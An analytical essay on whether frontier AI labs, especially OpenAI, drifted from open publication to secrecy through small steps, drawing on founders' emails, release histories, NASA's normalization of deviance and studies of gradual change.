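# How frontier AI labs moved from open publication to secrecy, and whether the change was ever decided as a whole

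## What an AI lab can publish, and what OpenAI promised in 2015

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and promised at the launch to share its research. In March 2023, the company announced its GPT-4 model but declined to disclose the model's size, training data or training method. Other frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have made similar moves. It is unclear whether anyone ever decided on this change as a whole or whether it resulted from smaller decisions, each made for its own reason.

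An AI lab can be "open" in several senses, and it can become more open in one while becoming less open in another.

### What there is to release

A trained model is a large file of numbers. Its designers start with an architecture, the layout of a calculation that turns an input (such as a stretch of text) into an output (such as a guess at the next word). The calculation contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are random at first. During training, a computer runs the calculation on many examples, measures the error in each guess, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. Developers don't program the finished behaviour directly. Chatbot developers usually add a later stage in which people rate the model's answers. The developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model's weights to raise the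 predicted score. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and change it by training it further.

Suppose a lab trains a language model called Heron and wants to make money from it. The lab can release or hold back at least eight separate things.

| Item | What outsiders get from it | What the lab does with Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Test scores and sample outputs | Publishes them |
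| Methods | What another team would need to rebuild the model: architecture, size, data, computing power, training procedure | Withholds them |
| Code | The programs that trained the model or that run it | Releases a small testing program, withholds the rest |
| Data | The training examples themselves | Withholds them |
| Weights | The model itself, to run and alter at will | Withholds them |
| Access | Use of the model, with or without its weights | Sells it by the query |
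| Safety findings | Results of tests for misuse, bias and dangerous abilities | Publishes eighty pages |
| Existence | The knowledge that there is such a model | Keeps it quiet for seven months, then announces it |

A firm building a customer-service bot would call Heron open because anyone with a credit card can use it, but a university group that wants to repeat the training would call it closed. A journalist who wants to know whether the training data included private medical records would not find out from the eighty pages of safety tests.

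Here, disclosure means telling outsiders how a model was made or how it behaves, and access means letting them use it. Heron comes with wide access and patchy disclosure. The opposite also occurs. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, told the public about its language model Gopher but let only its own staff study it. Openness can also vary within a single release. Meta released the architecture and weights of its LLaMA-2 model but kept back the reward model and the code for the human-feedback stage. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) uses this case to argue that openness should be judged component by component. A long technical document does not necessarily disclose methods, either. The papers and "model cards" that companies publish with new models typically contain too little detail for anyone to replicate the model, according to *Openness in AI and downstream governance*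 (2025).

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) is the best-known attempt to put these options in order. It distinguishes six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a website or app, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. At the most closed end, only a select group inside the developer knows that the system exists. The scale works well for describing access. A lab that hosts a model can cut a user off, but a lab that releases the weights cannot get them back. Weights can also leak, as those of the image model Stable Diffusion did in 2022, 12 days after Stability AI began hosting it. The scale is less useful for describing disclosure, because a lab can widen access to its models while sharing less about them. In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI let far more people use its models than ever before while telling them less about how it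 made those models.

The two are partly linked, because people can learn about a model by querying it. Solaiman notes that EleutherAI, a collective of researchers committed to openness, built testing software that outsiders used to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models from the paid interface alone.

A lab's reasons for withholding also depend on the item. For training data and documentation, Solaiman lists intellectual property, consent and privacy. For training code and detailed technical papers, she lists competition, intellectual property and misuse. A lab can therefore withhold a training recipe for both commercial and safety reasons, and an outsider who hears only the safety reason cannot easily tell how much the commercial one influenced the decision.

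### Why researchers published by default

In the mid-2010s, the publication norm in machine learning was to write up results and put the paper online at once. Computer scientists publish mainly through refereed conferences, which accept between 10% and 30% of submissions, and an author whose paper is rejected must wait months for the next deadline. Posting a preprint, a version made public before reviewers have accepted it, avoids the wait. Sutton and Gong (2017) matched the papers of 63 selective conferences against arXiv, the main public preprint server. Across computer science, the share of papers with a copy there had risen from 1% to 23% in ten years. At ICML, one of the two leading machine-learning conferences, the share was 65% in 2017, and authors had posted 48% of all the papers before the reviewers decided. In deep learning, the branch OpenAI worked in, follow-up work sometimes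 appeared at the same conference session as the paper it built on.

Those figures cover only papers that researchers submitted and a conference accepted. They are good evidence of how fast researchers shared that work, but they exclude results that companies kept to themselves, so they don't measure how much researchers held back.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in 2017, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, that staff at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu also regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it on preprint servers, sometimes with the source code. He attributes this mostly to researchers' careers. Researchers prefer employers who let them publish because publications build a reputation they can take to their next job, and the most talented young people have the most to gain. In his account, companies that want to hire them therefore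 have a self-interested reason to allow publication. He adds that a firm can profit from an idea it gives away if it owns something that the idea makes more valuable. Google and Facebook, which earned their money from advertising, met that condition. OpenAI had no such business when it later needed revenue, and the business scholars Legenvre and Autio, in *OpenAI*, cite this in explaining why it turned to selling its models directly.

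Apple used to ban its AI researchers from publishing, to protect future products. *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper* (Reisinger, 2016) reports that the ban led some people to doubt that Apple was at the cutting edge and hurt its ability to attract top researchers. Apple dropped the ban in December 2016, announcing the change on a single slide at the NIPS conference (*Apple’s AI team publishes its first research paper*, The Christian Science Monitor, 2016). Even then it did not explain how it chose what to publish, and Reisinger noted that its competitors kept some advances secret as well.

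Publishing was a custom that no authority enforced. Apple had broken no rule, and the only penalty was that some good people preferred to work elsewhere. Conferences disagreed even about preprints. ICML allowed them, while two other conferences in 2017 asked authors not to post them during review. A custom that depends on recruitment can weaken without anyone repealing a rule, when researchers find other reasons to take a job, such as money or the use of very large computers.

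### The announcement of December 2015

In a launch post signed by Brockman and Sutskever on 11 December, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit free of any need to make a financial return. Its backers had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend a tiny fraction in the next few years. The post covered sharing in three sentences, starting with OpenAI's aim to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". Researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and OpenAI would share any patents with the world. It would collaborate freely with other institutions, and it expected to work with companies "to research and deploy new technologies".

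Read literally, this is a modest commitment. Its firmest part concerns patents, which OpenAI did not yet have and might never have obtained. The post encourages publication but does not require it, and a blog post would count as well as a paper or code. Brockman and Sutskever did not mention weights, training data or safety findings. They did not promise outsiders access to OpenAI's models or rule out charging for it. They named no exceptions, for safety or for competition, and no procedure for changing the policy.

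Still, a reader in 2015 could reasonably have taken it to promise more. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit soon after the launch, which Futurism reproduced in edited form, founding team member Wojciech Zaremba said that OpenAI intended to do most of its research on publicly available datasets. If it came to depend on a company's private data, he said, it would try to persuade the company to release an anonymised version, or else cut back its use. When the code and data are both public, another team can train its own copy of a model whose weights are unpublished, provided that training is cheap, a condition that mattered a great deal once models grew.

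When OpenAI promised to publish its research, it was offering roughly what Google's researchers already did. On the day OpenAI launched, Fortune (2015) wrote that existing companies often shared their AI work through research papers, but that commercial interests ultimately guided that work. OpenAI differed in having no shareholders, and so would have no commercial reason to stop publishing.

The Reddit session also contains the clearest early statement of how conditional OpenAI's openness was. Sutskever said the "Open" in the name meant that "we want everyone to benefit from the fruits of AI". He described publishing papers and releasing code as the best strategy "today", and said OpenAI would keep re-evaluating it. When another questioner asked what would happen if openness and safety conflicted, Brockman replied that only the mission was immutable and that "everything else is a tactic".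 He could imagine writing proprietary code for a company as a very rare exception. He also promised, as the launch post had not, that OpenAI would be "open and transparent about any changes in approach", unless that seemed unsafe.

Legenvre and Autio conclude that OpenAI was never meant to be a purely open-source research group, and the founders' answers on Reddit support this. Those answers qualified the promise of openness, but the launch post, which far more people were likely to read and quote, did not.

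OpenAI later put a stricter version of this promise on its website. In the copy of its "About" page that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy filed with a March 2017 grant, OpenAI pledged that it "will not keep information private for private benefit", and said that in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private over safety concerns. The launch post had encouraged publication in general, whereas this page ruled out secrecy for private benefit and allowed it for safety. Formal processes imply that somebody would weigh the case before the lab withheld anything. The pledge still left room for argument, because a lab that believes its own success is good for humanity can regard a commercial lead as a public benefit.

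### The first releases

OpenAI's first well-known release was Gym, a free toolkit for reinforcement learning, on 27 April 2016. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good ones. Gym came with ready-made tasks, including Atari games, Go on a small board and simulated robots, and a website where researchers could upload their results. OpenAI's post on the toolkit explained that small differences in how researchers set up a task could drastically change its difficulty, which made published results hard to reproduce or compare. Each Gym task therefore had a version number, which OpenAI would update whenever it changed the task. The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s OpenAI wants you to train your AI bots* (2016) presented the toolkit as a first step toward keeping the promise to share research.

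Gym was useful and OpenAI gave it away, though some of the robot tasks needed a licence for someone else's physics engine. Releasing it was an easy test of the promise, because OpenAI had built the toolkit to speed up its own research and lost little when others used it too. In 2018 OpenAI released Gym Retro, a similar platform for older video games. Both were research code, not trained models that customers might have paid for or criminals might have misused.

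### The later steps in order

*The Openness of AI* (Harrison, Mulyar and colleagues, 2023), a history from the research arm of an investment firm, gives the dates up to 2023. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded the 2025 remark.

- **April 2018:** OpenAI issues the Charter, a statement of principles in which it expects to publish less in future.
- **June 2018:** OpenAI publishes the paper on its first GPT language model.
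- **February 2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2 and holds back the full model, which it releases in November after smaller versions.
- **March 2019:** OpenAI announces a for-profit arm that caps investors' returns.
- **July 2019:** Microsoft invests $1 billion.
- **May 2020:** OpenAI publishes a paper on GPT-3, a model that customers then query on its servers without receiving the weights.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public.
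- **March 2023:** OpenAI announces GPT-4 and withholds its methods, citing competition and safety.
- **Early 2025:** Altman, answering a question about releasing weights, says that OpenAI has been "on the wrong side of history".

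## What makes a change of norm "creeping"

A change of norm is creeping when it results from a series of smaller decisions and nobody weighs the change as a whole. OpenAI's move toward publishing less would not be creeping if its leaders had settled on it in one meeting, announced it years ahead or planned it privately.

### Four conditions and four other descriptions

A change of norm is creeping when all of these are true:

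1. People relied on the old norm. They took jobs, gave money or planned their own work in the expectation that it would hold.
2. Practice left the norm in steps, each close to the one before.
3. The people who judged each step compared it with the previous step and not with the starting point.
4. Nobody put the total change, as a single question, to the people it affected.

A creeping change of norm can be for the better, but the people it affects never get the chance to refuse it as a whole.

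Suppose a town library has always closed at nine in the evening. One winter the director moves closing time to a quarter to nine to save on heating. In spring a librarian leaves, and it moves to half past eight. Each notice gives the new hour and the one it replaces, and readers grumble about fifteen minutes. Four years later the library closes at five, so most people with day jobs can no longer use it on weekdays, and nobody ever asked residents whether they wanted that.

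The same library could have come to close at five in other ways. In an open revision, the director asks readers to vote on closing at five, and they agree. In a sudden break, readers turn up one Monday at six and find the door locked. Nobody consulted them, but the change is obvious. In a change announced in advance, the director says she expects to shorten the hours over the coming years, then does so a quarter-hour at a time. In a concealed plan, she decides on five o'clock at the start, tells no one, and cuts a quarter-hour at a time because she expects readers won't fight over fifteen minutes.

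A creeping change is easy to tell from a sudden break or an open revision. It is harder to tell from a change announced in advance, because the answer depends on what the announcement contains. An announcement of "shorter hours" gives readers a reason to remember the original closing time and a chance to ask how much shorter the hours will be. But it doesn't mention five o'clock, so they can't accept or reject that closing time. A vague announcement therefore weakens the claim that a change was creeping but doesn't refute it.

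If a library shortens its hours in small steps, readers who see only the notices on the door can't tell whether the director secretly planned the whole reduction. The change creeps up on the readers either way, but not on a director who planned it. A claim that a norm crept therefore has to specify who lost sight of the whole change.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The best-known study of people judging each step by the last is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about NASA. The space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments against hot gas. On 28 January 1986 a booster joint on the shuttle Challenger leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The conventional account blamed managers who knowingly overrode engineers' warnings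 to keep to the schedule. Vaughan argued that the launch was a disastrous mistake that involved no misconduct.

In her reconstruction, the same sequence recurred for years. Engineers found a sign of possible danger, such as a ring that hot gas had eroded, and officially acknowledged it as such. They then reviewed the evidence, worked out what had gone wrong and tried to fix it. At one stage they added a heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The review was followed by a formal decision that the remaining risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew.

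When the shuttle came back safely with a damaged ring, its return became evidence at the next review in favour of flying with one. When engineers found more damage, they compared it with the damage they had last accepted. NASA's standard for acceptable performance in the joint thus went from conservative in 1977 to very risky in 1986. Nobody at the agency chose this change, and the agency did not realise it had happened.

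Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. Times Higher Education quotes her as saying that behaviour outsiders see as deviant "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation". People at NASA followed every prescribed procedure, as Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* recounts. The standard shifted through those procedures, not through carelessness. In a passage that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reproduces, Vaughan writes that no one was playing "Russian roulette", because their own analysis and the run of safe returns had convinced engineers and managers that it was safe to fly.

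Some engineers did object to the last launch because of the cold, but Columbia Magazine reports that they lacked the data to persuade managers that flying was unsafe. By then, those who wanted to wait effectively had to prove their case, and supporters of the launch could point to years of accepted damage.

*Theorizing disaster* (2004) describes how mistakes in Vaughan's analysis led her to mistakes in the documentary record, and from there to this revisionist explanation. Anyone who studies an AI lab from the outside faces a similar difficulty, because a series of dated decisions can fit both wrongdoing and drift until somebody finds out what the participants believed at the time.

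Vaughan later saw the same gradual slide in the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia, which a piece of foam had struck. The foam problem also had a long history. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a similar piece for reporters, discounted foam as a probable cause and said, "We were comfortable with it."

Both of these cases ended in disaster, which is why people studied them. An agency that correctly learned from experience that a defect was harmless would also have found, reviewed and accepted it, so that sequence alone doesn't prove bad judgement. NASA's error was to treat survival as strong evidence of safety, when a damaged ring holding on a mild day is only weak evidence about what will happen on a cold day.

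### Baselines that move when people do

At NASA, formal reviews carried each accepted level of damage forward. Turnover can have the same effect without any review. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described what he called the shifting baseline syndrome, in which each generation of fisheries scientists measures losses from the stocks it found at the start of its career. If three generations in a row each see a 30% decline, about two-thirds of the fish are gone, but no generation has seen more than 30% disappear.

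Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, gathered 73 studies that compared people of different ages, or with different lengths of experience, on what they considered a normal environment or how much they thought it had changed. Of the 77 measures in these studies, 64 showed a clear difference, and in 55 of those (86%) older people held the higher baseline. The pattern held for fish, rainfall, wildlife and water.

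This is decent evidence that the effect is common, but poor evidence of how large it is. Soga and Gaston counted the direction of each result without regard to its size or statistical significance, because the studies were too different to pool. About 80% of the measures came from people such as fishers and farmers. Soga and Gaston also suspect that some fisheries researchers who found no difference between age groups never published. A gap between old and young doesn't establish that the old remember correctly without an independent record of how many fish there were.

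*A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* distinguishes generational amnesia, in which newcomers start from a lower baseline, from personal amnesia, in which people misjudge changes within their own lifetime. It also describes a British conservation committee that adopted a recent baseline in 2012. The committee used data from the previous ten years to set restoration goals for a protected area on the Dogger Bank, in the North Sea, although the area had changed vastly since the early nineteenth century.

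In a fast-growing company, a generation can be very short. If a lab doubles its staff in a year, half of the people who hear about a new policy at the end of that year never worked under the policies dropped before the year began. To them, the current policy is how the company works. They could look up the older policies, since an AI lab's early papers and blog posts usually stay online, whereas nobody can now count the fish of 1850. Newcomers would lose the old baseline mainly because nothing prompts them to check it.

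### The penny-jar experiments

Neither the history of NASA nor a survey of fishers can isolate the effect of gradualness, because nobody observed the same change happening all at once. Gino and Bazerman (2009) set out to make that comparison in a laboratory in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*.

In their first study, 76 people, mostly students, looked at photographs of a jar of pennies and accepted or rejected estimates of the money in it. To accept an estimate, a participant had to sign a statement that she honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached the same $14 in round 11. Both groups then judged identical estimates for six rounds. Participants earned 4% of any estimate they approved,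 but a computer checked one approval in ten at random and fined them $5 if the estimate was off by more than 10%.

Over those six rounds, participants approved 52% of the inflated estimates when the inflation had been gradual and 24% when it had been abrupt. The relative gap was widest at the jump, when 26% of the gradual group approved and only 3% of the abrupt group did. By the last round, however, approval in the abrupt group had climbed to 37%, so on these figures people also seem to get used to a sudden break, and quite fast.

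Gino and Bazerman ran three more studies to find out why. In one, with 148 people, they paid some participants a flat fee, so that approving a false estimate earned them nothing extra. The gap remained, with approval at 31% in the gradual group and 16% in the abrupt one. In another, with 65 people, participants earned $1 for each correct verdict, and approval fell to 19% in the gradual group and 3% in the abrupt one. In the third, with 74 people, participants estimated the jar's contents themselves in the last four rounds and were paid for accuracy. The gradual group guessed $11.14 on average, and the others guessed $10.23. The gradual group had partly come to believe that the jar held more money, so some of the effect may have come from misjudging the pennies rather than from greater tolerance of dishonesty.

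These results have not held up. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that it did not confirm the original results, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. His statement is on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record who handled the data in their joint papers. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and Bazerman never had the raw data. FORRT's *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one failed attempt, perhaps the same one, and no successful ones.

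In 2025, Gino became the first Harvard faculty member to lose tenure, according to GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025). The case began in 2021 with accusations of research misconduct, which she denies. The failed replication means that nobody should rely on the 52% and 24% figures, but it does not prove that anyone falsified the data in this paper.

Studies disagree on a related question, whether people's own cheating grows by small steps. Welsh and colleagues, in *The Slippery Slope* (2015), found that it does. As Reeck and Ariely summarise the design in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (2025), incentives to cheat rose gradually for some participants and abruptly for others. Everyone faced the same final temptation, and the gradual group cheated most. In the four experiments reported in *The Road to Bribery and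 Corruption* (2017), however, people were more likely to commit severe corruption when the chance came abruptly than when they had first engaged in minor forms.

*How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that the way people were paid affected how their lying changed over time. In the experiment, 76 students reported 20 dice rolls, with more money for higher numbers. When the students expected pay for one randomly chosen roll, lying increased over the rounds. When their pay was based on the total of all the rolls, lying rose at first and then fell.

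Psychology has no reliable rule that people overlook gradual changes. A claim that an AI lab's staff failed to notice one therefore needs evidence from what they said and did.

### How acceptable steps could reach an unacceptable total

Suppose someone objects to a change only when it is larger than some threshold *t*, and she measures each change from the practice just before it. If each step has size *d*, and *d* is smaller than *t*, she never objects. After *n* steps, the practice has moved by *n* × *d*, which is more than *t* once *n* is greater than *t*/*d*. With steps of 40 cents and a tolerance of $1, three steps add up to $1.20, a change she would have refused if it had come all at once.

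The argument from small steps differs from the political slippery-slope argument, in which someone opposes a harmless first step by predicting that a harmful one will follow. It doesn't depend on a prediction or on the first step having caused the last. It does depend on several assumptions, any of which could be wrong.

One feature of a creeping change of norm is that people compare each step with the previous one rather than with the original norm. This is a factual claim about particular people, and a single colleague who remembers the original norm can interrupt the process if she is in a position to object.

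Another feature of creeping change is that every step is small, but the size of a step depends on how the history is divided. If a lab withholds a model's size, data and training procedure on the same day, that could be one large step or three small ones. Someone determined to find creeping change can always divide the history into smaller steps. Fixing the unit in advance, for instance by counting each major model release as one step, prevents this.

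The arithmetic also works only if the steps add up on a single scale, as pennies do, and the things a lab can withhold don't. If the makers of Heron withhold the weights but publish the methods, a well-funded outside team can rebuild the model. If they withhold the methods but release the weights, outsiders can run and alter it. If they withhold both, outsiders lose both routes, which is a greater loss than the two separate ones would suggest. A reviewer who considers each item by itself, without asking what outsiders will have left afterwards, will therefore underrate whichever one goes last. A lab can also reverse a step by releasing something it would previously have kept.

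The most contestable assumption is that the total change is unacceptable. A publication norm that suited small experimental programs may be wrong for a model that could help someone build a weapon. If new evidence justifies every step, it also justifies the total, even though nobody ever voted on it. Whether the norm crept therefore depends on the reasons people gave at the time. A reason is a sign of honest adjustment if it would have persuaded someone who had seen none of the earlier steps. Arguing that "we did nearly this much last time" is a sign of drift, and NASA relied on that argument a good deal.

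### Where a publication norm differs from an O-ring

An O-ring has a design specification, so engineers could compare the damage they measured with what the designers had expected, even if they later stopped doing so. There is no comparable standard for openness. OpenAI's launch announcement set no minimum level of openness, and its later pledge against secrecy for private benefit was open to interpretation. Historians will therefore have more trouble naming the release with which a lab first broke a custom than the flight on which an O-ring first eroded.

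Publishing less is also not misconduct in itself. Participants who knowingly approved a false estimate were endorsing a lie, whereas a company that keeps its methods private is doing what most companies do. So an employee who watched a lab publish less and didn't object may have missed the change, or may have noticed it and agreed with it.

Outsiders were also better placed to notice. The public can't see damage to a seal inside a rocket booster, but any specialist who reads a technical paper can see that it omits the model's size. A whole field is therefore less likely to have missed what was happening. But publishing too little does not necessarily lead to an accident that would force an inquiry like the one that let Vaughan reconstruct NASA's decisions.

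### What would count as evidence

| Condition | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People relied on the norm | Staff, donors or outside researchers wrote at the time that they had joined, given money or planned work because the lab would publish | They treated the promise as a slogan, or knew its qualifications and planned for them |
| Practice moved in small steps | In a dated inventory, each major release withholds one or two more items than the last | A single release accounts for most of the change |
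| People judged each step by the last | Memos, posts and staff discussions compare each release with the previous model | The people deciding compared it with the original promise |
| Nobody put the total as one question | No board, staff meeting or consultation considered the end state | People with the power to reject the end state discussed a document that described it |

For labs that never made a promise like OpenAI's, evidence of reliance would have to show that people relied on the custom of publishing across the field. Outside researchers, for example, might have built their work on the assumption that the big companies would keep publishing.

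Anyone can compile the inventory of releases from public documents, but board minutes and internal messages stay private unless a lawsuit or a leak exposes them. The lack of a public record of debate is therefore only weak evidence that no debate took place. A message from the week of the decision is also better evidence than an interview years later, because a former employee who left in anger may remember the change as more obvious than it seemed to her at the time.

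Evidence of a concealed plan would be a private document, written before the first step, that sets out roughly where the lab meant to end up. Evidence of an announced change would be a public statement early and specific enough for a reader to foresee the result.

Comparing companies would help test the claim that competition would have made the labs secretive anyway. If labs that had never promised openness became secretive at about the same time and to about the same degree, competitive pressure was probably enough to cause the change. That would explain why OpenAI changed, but its norm could still have crept, because a company under pressure can put the whole question to its staff or give up openness a little at a time.

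## Did OpenAI announce the change in advance?

In April 2018, ten months before it held back GPT-2, OpenAI said publicly that it expected to publish less. Its founders had been discussing limits on openness since June 2015, six months before OpenAI launched. One could therefore argue that the founders always intended to share less as AI became more capable, and said so in advance, rather than drifting into secrecy.

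That argument combines a claim about what the founders privately intended with a claim about what they told the public. A plan known only to the founders would not have warned staff, donors or outside researchers. The private evidence is mostly emails, which *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects from Musk's lawsuit against Altman and from OpenAI's own posts. Both sides had reasons to release some messages and not others, and the founders also talked by phone, so a topic's absence from the emails is only weak evidence that they didn't discuss it.

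### What the founders discussed before the launch

In May 2015 Altman suggested to Musk a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. On 24 June he proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people, including the two of them, decide how to use it for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious. They would also have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk replied that night, "Agree on all."

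So before Altman and Musk had promised anyone that they would share their work, they already expected to keep some of it private. Altman didn't say which work or why.

In October he made a more specific proposal, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). A Safety Board would be the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. He and Musk would be its first members, and up to three others might join over the following year. On 20 November he suggested a different mechanism in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published. The bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Musk replied about corporate structure and pay but did not mention the rule.

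Under such contracts, every researcher would have known from the first day that some work might stay private, and who would decide. It is unclear whether the founders ever carried out the idea. The bylaws attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with the California attorney general, have ten articles on matters such as the board, officers and grants. Their table of contents lists nothing on releasing technology, though a clause could sit under another heading. The board had authority over all the organisation's activities, so it could have stopped a release without a special rule. The directors were also the only members and had the exclusive right to amend the bylaws, so they could have removed any consent rule they adopted.

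The evidence on the contracts is weaker. Two days after Altman's email, Brockman showed Musk the message he was sending to recruits. It covered the offer letter, the benefits and a forthcoming agreement on confidential information and inventions, but did not mention board consent. The agreement itself may have included the rule.

OpenAI publicly qualified the promise in one founding document, the certificate of incorporation it filed in Delaware three days before the launch. In it, OpenAI committed to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". It did not define "when applicable", and few job applicants would have read the certificate.

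They were more likely to read interviews. Around the launch, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that "any of the work that we do will be available to everyone". About three weeks earlier, he had proposed giving the board a veto over dangerous releases. Interviews are looser than bylaws, but Altman left out an exception he had proposed himself.

### Why openness might be dangerous

Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander quoted that interview in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) and attacked the strategy behind it. He bases his argument on the assumption of a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly an animal's ability to far beyond a human's in a very short time. He also assumes that such a system is hard to control, so its makers must test it for years before they can trust it.

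He then imagines two developers. Dr. Good tests his AI until he is confident that it is safe. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first, and he wins any fair race because he skips the tests. Dr. Good can still win if the best researchers understand the danger and join him, which gives him a lead. But if he publishes his designs, he loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on the AI while Dr. Good is still testing. Under full openness, the most careless developer with enough computers therefore determines how fast everyone moves.

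Alexander accepted that openness would make sense if AI improved slowly and were easy to control, since it would stop one company from gaining too much power by being the only one with AI. He thought this benefit was too uncertain to justify the risk. He hoped that OpenAI's leaders had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly".

Bostrom, whose paper on openness first appeared as a technical report in 2016, developed the same worry more cautiously. He argued that openness about source code and science could make the final race closer, so that a developer would be more likely to lose if it used any safety method that took time or reduced performance. Suppose a safe design needs six more months of work after the AI works. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still finish first. But if its competitors all have the same code, it can't wait that long without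 being overtaken, and if there are enough competitors, at least one will probably go ahead without the safeguards.

Bostrom expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good, and he did not conclude that labs should be secret. He noted that a closer race makes it harder for one small group to monopolise advanced AI. Sharing safety techniques and stating one's goals seemed to him beneficial in both the short and the long run, but sharing code, science and perhaps capabilities might not be.

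Altman had already replied in the Levy interview that because most people are good, many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could restrain a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else. Alexander thought this assumed away the control problem, because it presupposes that each AI is under somebody's control. Bostrom added that AIs built from the same published code might all have the same flaw, in which case having many of them would not help.

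Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned whether the takeoff would be fast, and expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing resources. If only a few organisations own enough computers, a careless person who downloads a design can't do much with it. That weakens Alexander's case against publishing, but also OpenAI's case for it, since free designs don't give power to people who can't run them.

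In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) looked for a compromise. She thought papers and data were more useful to other researchers than code, and less dangerous because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper alone. She suggested that a lab could publish the code that defines an AI's goals and withhold the code that makes it effective at pursuing them. She also proposed that the leading companies jointly write guidelines on what to share, but admitted that outsiders would struggle to check whether a company followed them.

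This was a serious argument, and OpenAI's leaders did not invent it to excuse secrecy. But nobody in the exchange offered a way to tell when research had become too dangerous to publish. Any lab can also see itself as Dr. Good and its competitors as Dr. Amoral, so a lab that would profit from secrecy can sincerely give Alexander's reason for it.

### Sutskever's email of January 2016

On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, OpenAI's main competitor, about the interviews in which Musk and others at OpenAI had praised open-sourcing AI. Hassabis wrote that openness was no "panacea" for safety and might increase the danger, and that Alexander's post explained some of the reasons. Early published copies hid his name, but a trial document in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) identifies him as the sender. It is unclear whether OpenAI's openness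 helped or hurt DeepMind, which could use whatever OpenAI published but was also competing for researchers whom the promise of openness helped OpenAI recruit.

Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He summarised Alexander's scenario and accepted that OpenAI should "start being less open" as advanced AI came nearer. He wrote that OpenAI's name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy "in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

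This exchange comes closer to a plan than any other document from these years. Sutskever described a lab that spreads the benefits of AI while keeping the science to itself, which is roughly what OpenAI became when it sold access to GPT-4 and withheld its methods. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange because of that resemblance. Sutskever's reason for secrecy was the hard takeoff, and he did not mention revenue or competitors. He also did not say how the lab would recognise that it was getting close to building AI, or who would decide. Musk's one-word reply is evidence that he agreed, but not that the founders had thought the plan through, and the published thread contains no reply from Altman or Brockman.

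Sutskever's public answers on Reddit showed that the policy might change, and the email also showed in which direction.

The remark about recruitment, like the emails around the launch, suggests the founders believed that researchers would choose a job partly because the lab published. Three days before the launch, Musk wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent", and on launch day Altman warned him that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers". The emails don't record the recruits' own reasons, but if the founders were right, some staff relied on the publication norm when they joined, which is one of the conditions for calling its later erosion creeping.

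### From danger to competition

In March 2016 a fact-checker at Wired asked Brockman whether it was accurate to say that OpenAI was giving away "ALL of its research". Brockman sent a draft answer to Musk and Musk's chief of staff. He wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He also wrote that OpenAI would in any case give away the benefits of all its research. Musk approved the draft, replying "Sounds good."

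The draft is milder than Sutskever's email. "Not immediately" suggests a delay, and danger is the only reason given. But Brockman made the same distinction between the research, which OpenAI might withhold, and the benefits, which it would share. The fact-checker's question also indicates how a journalist could see OpenAI a little over three months after the launch.

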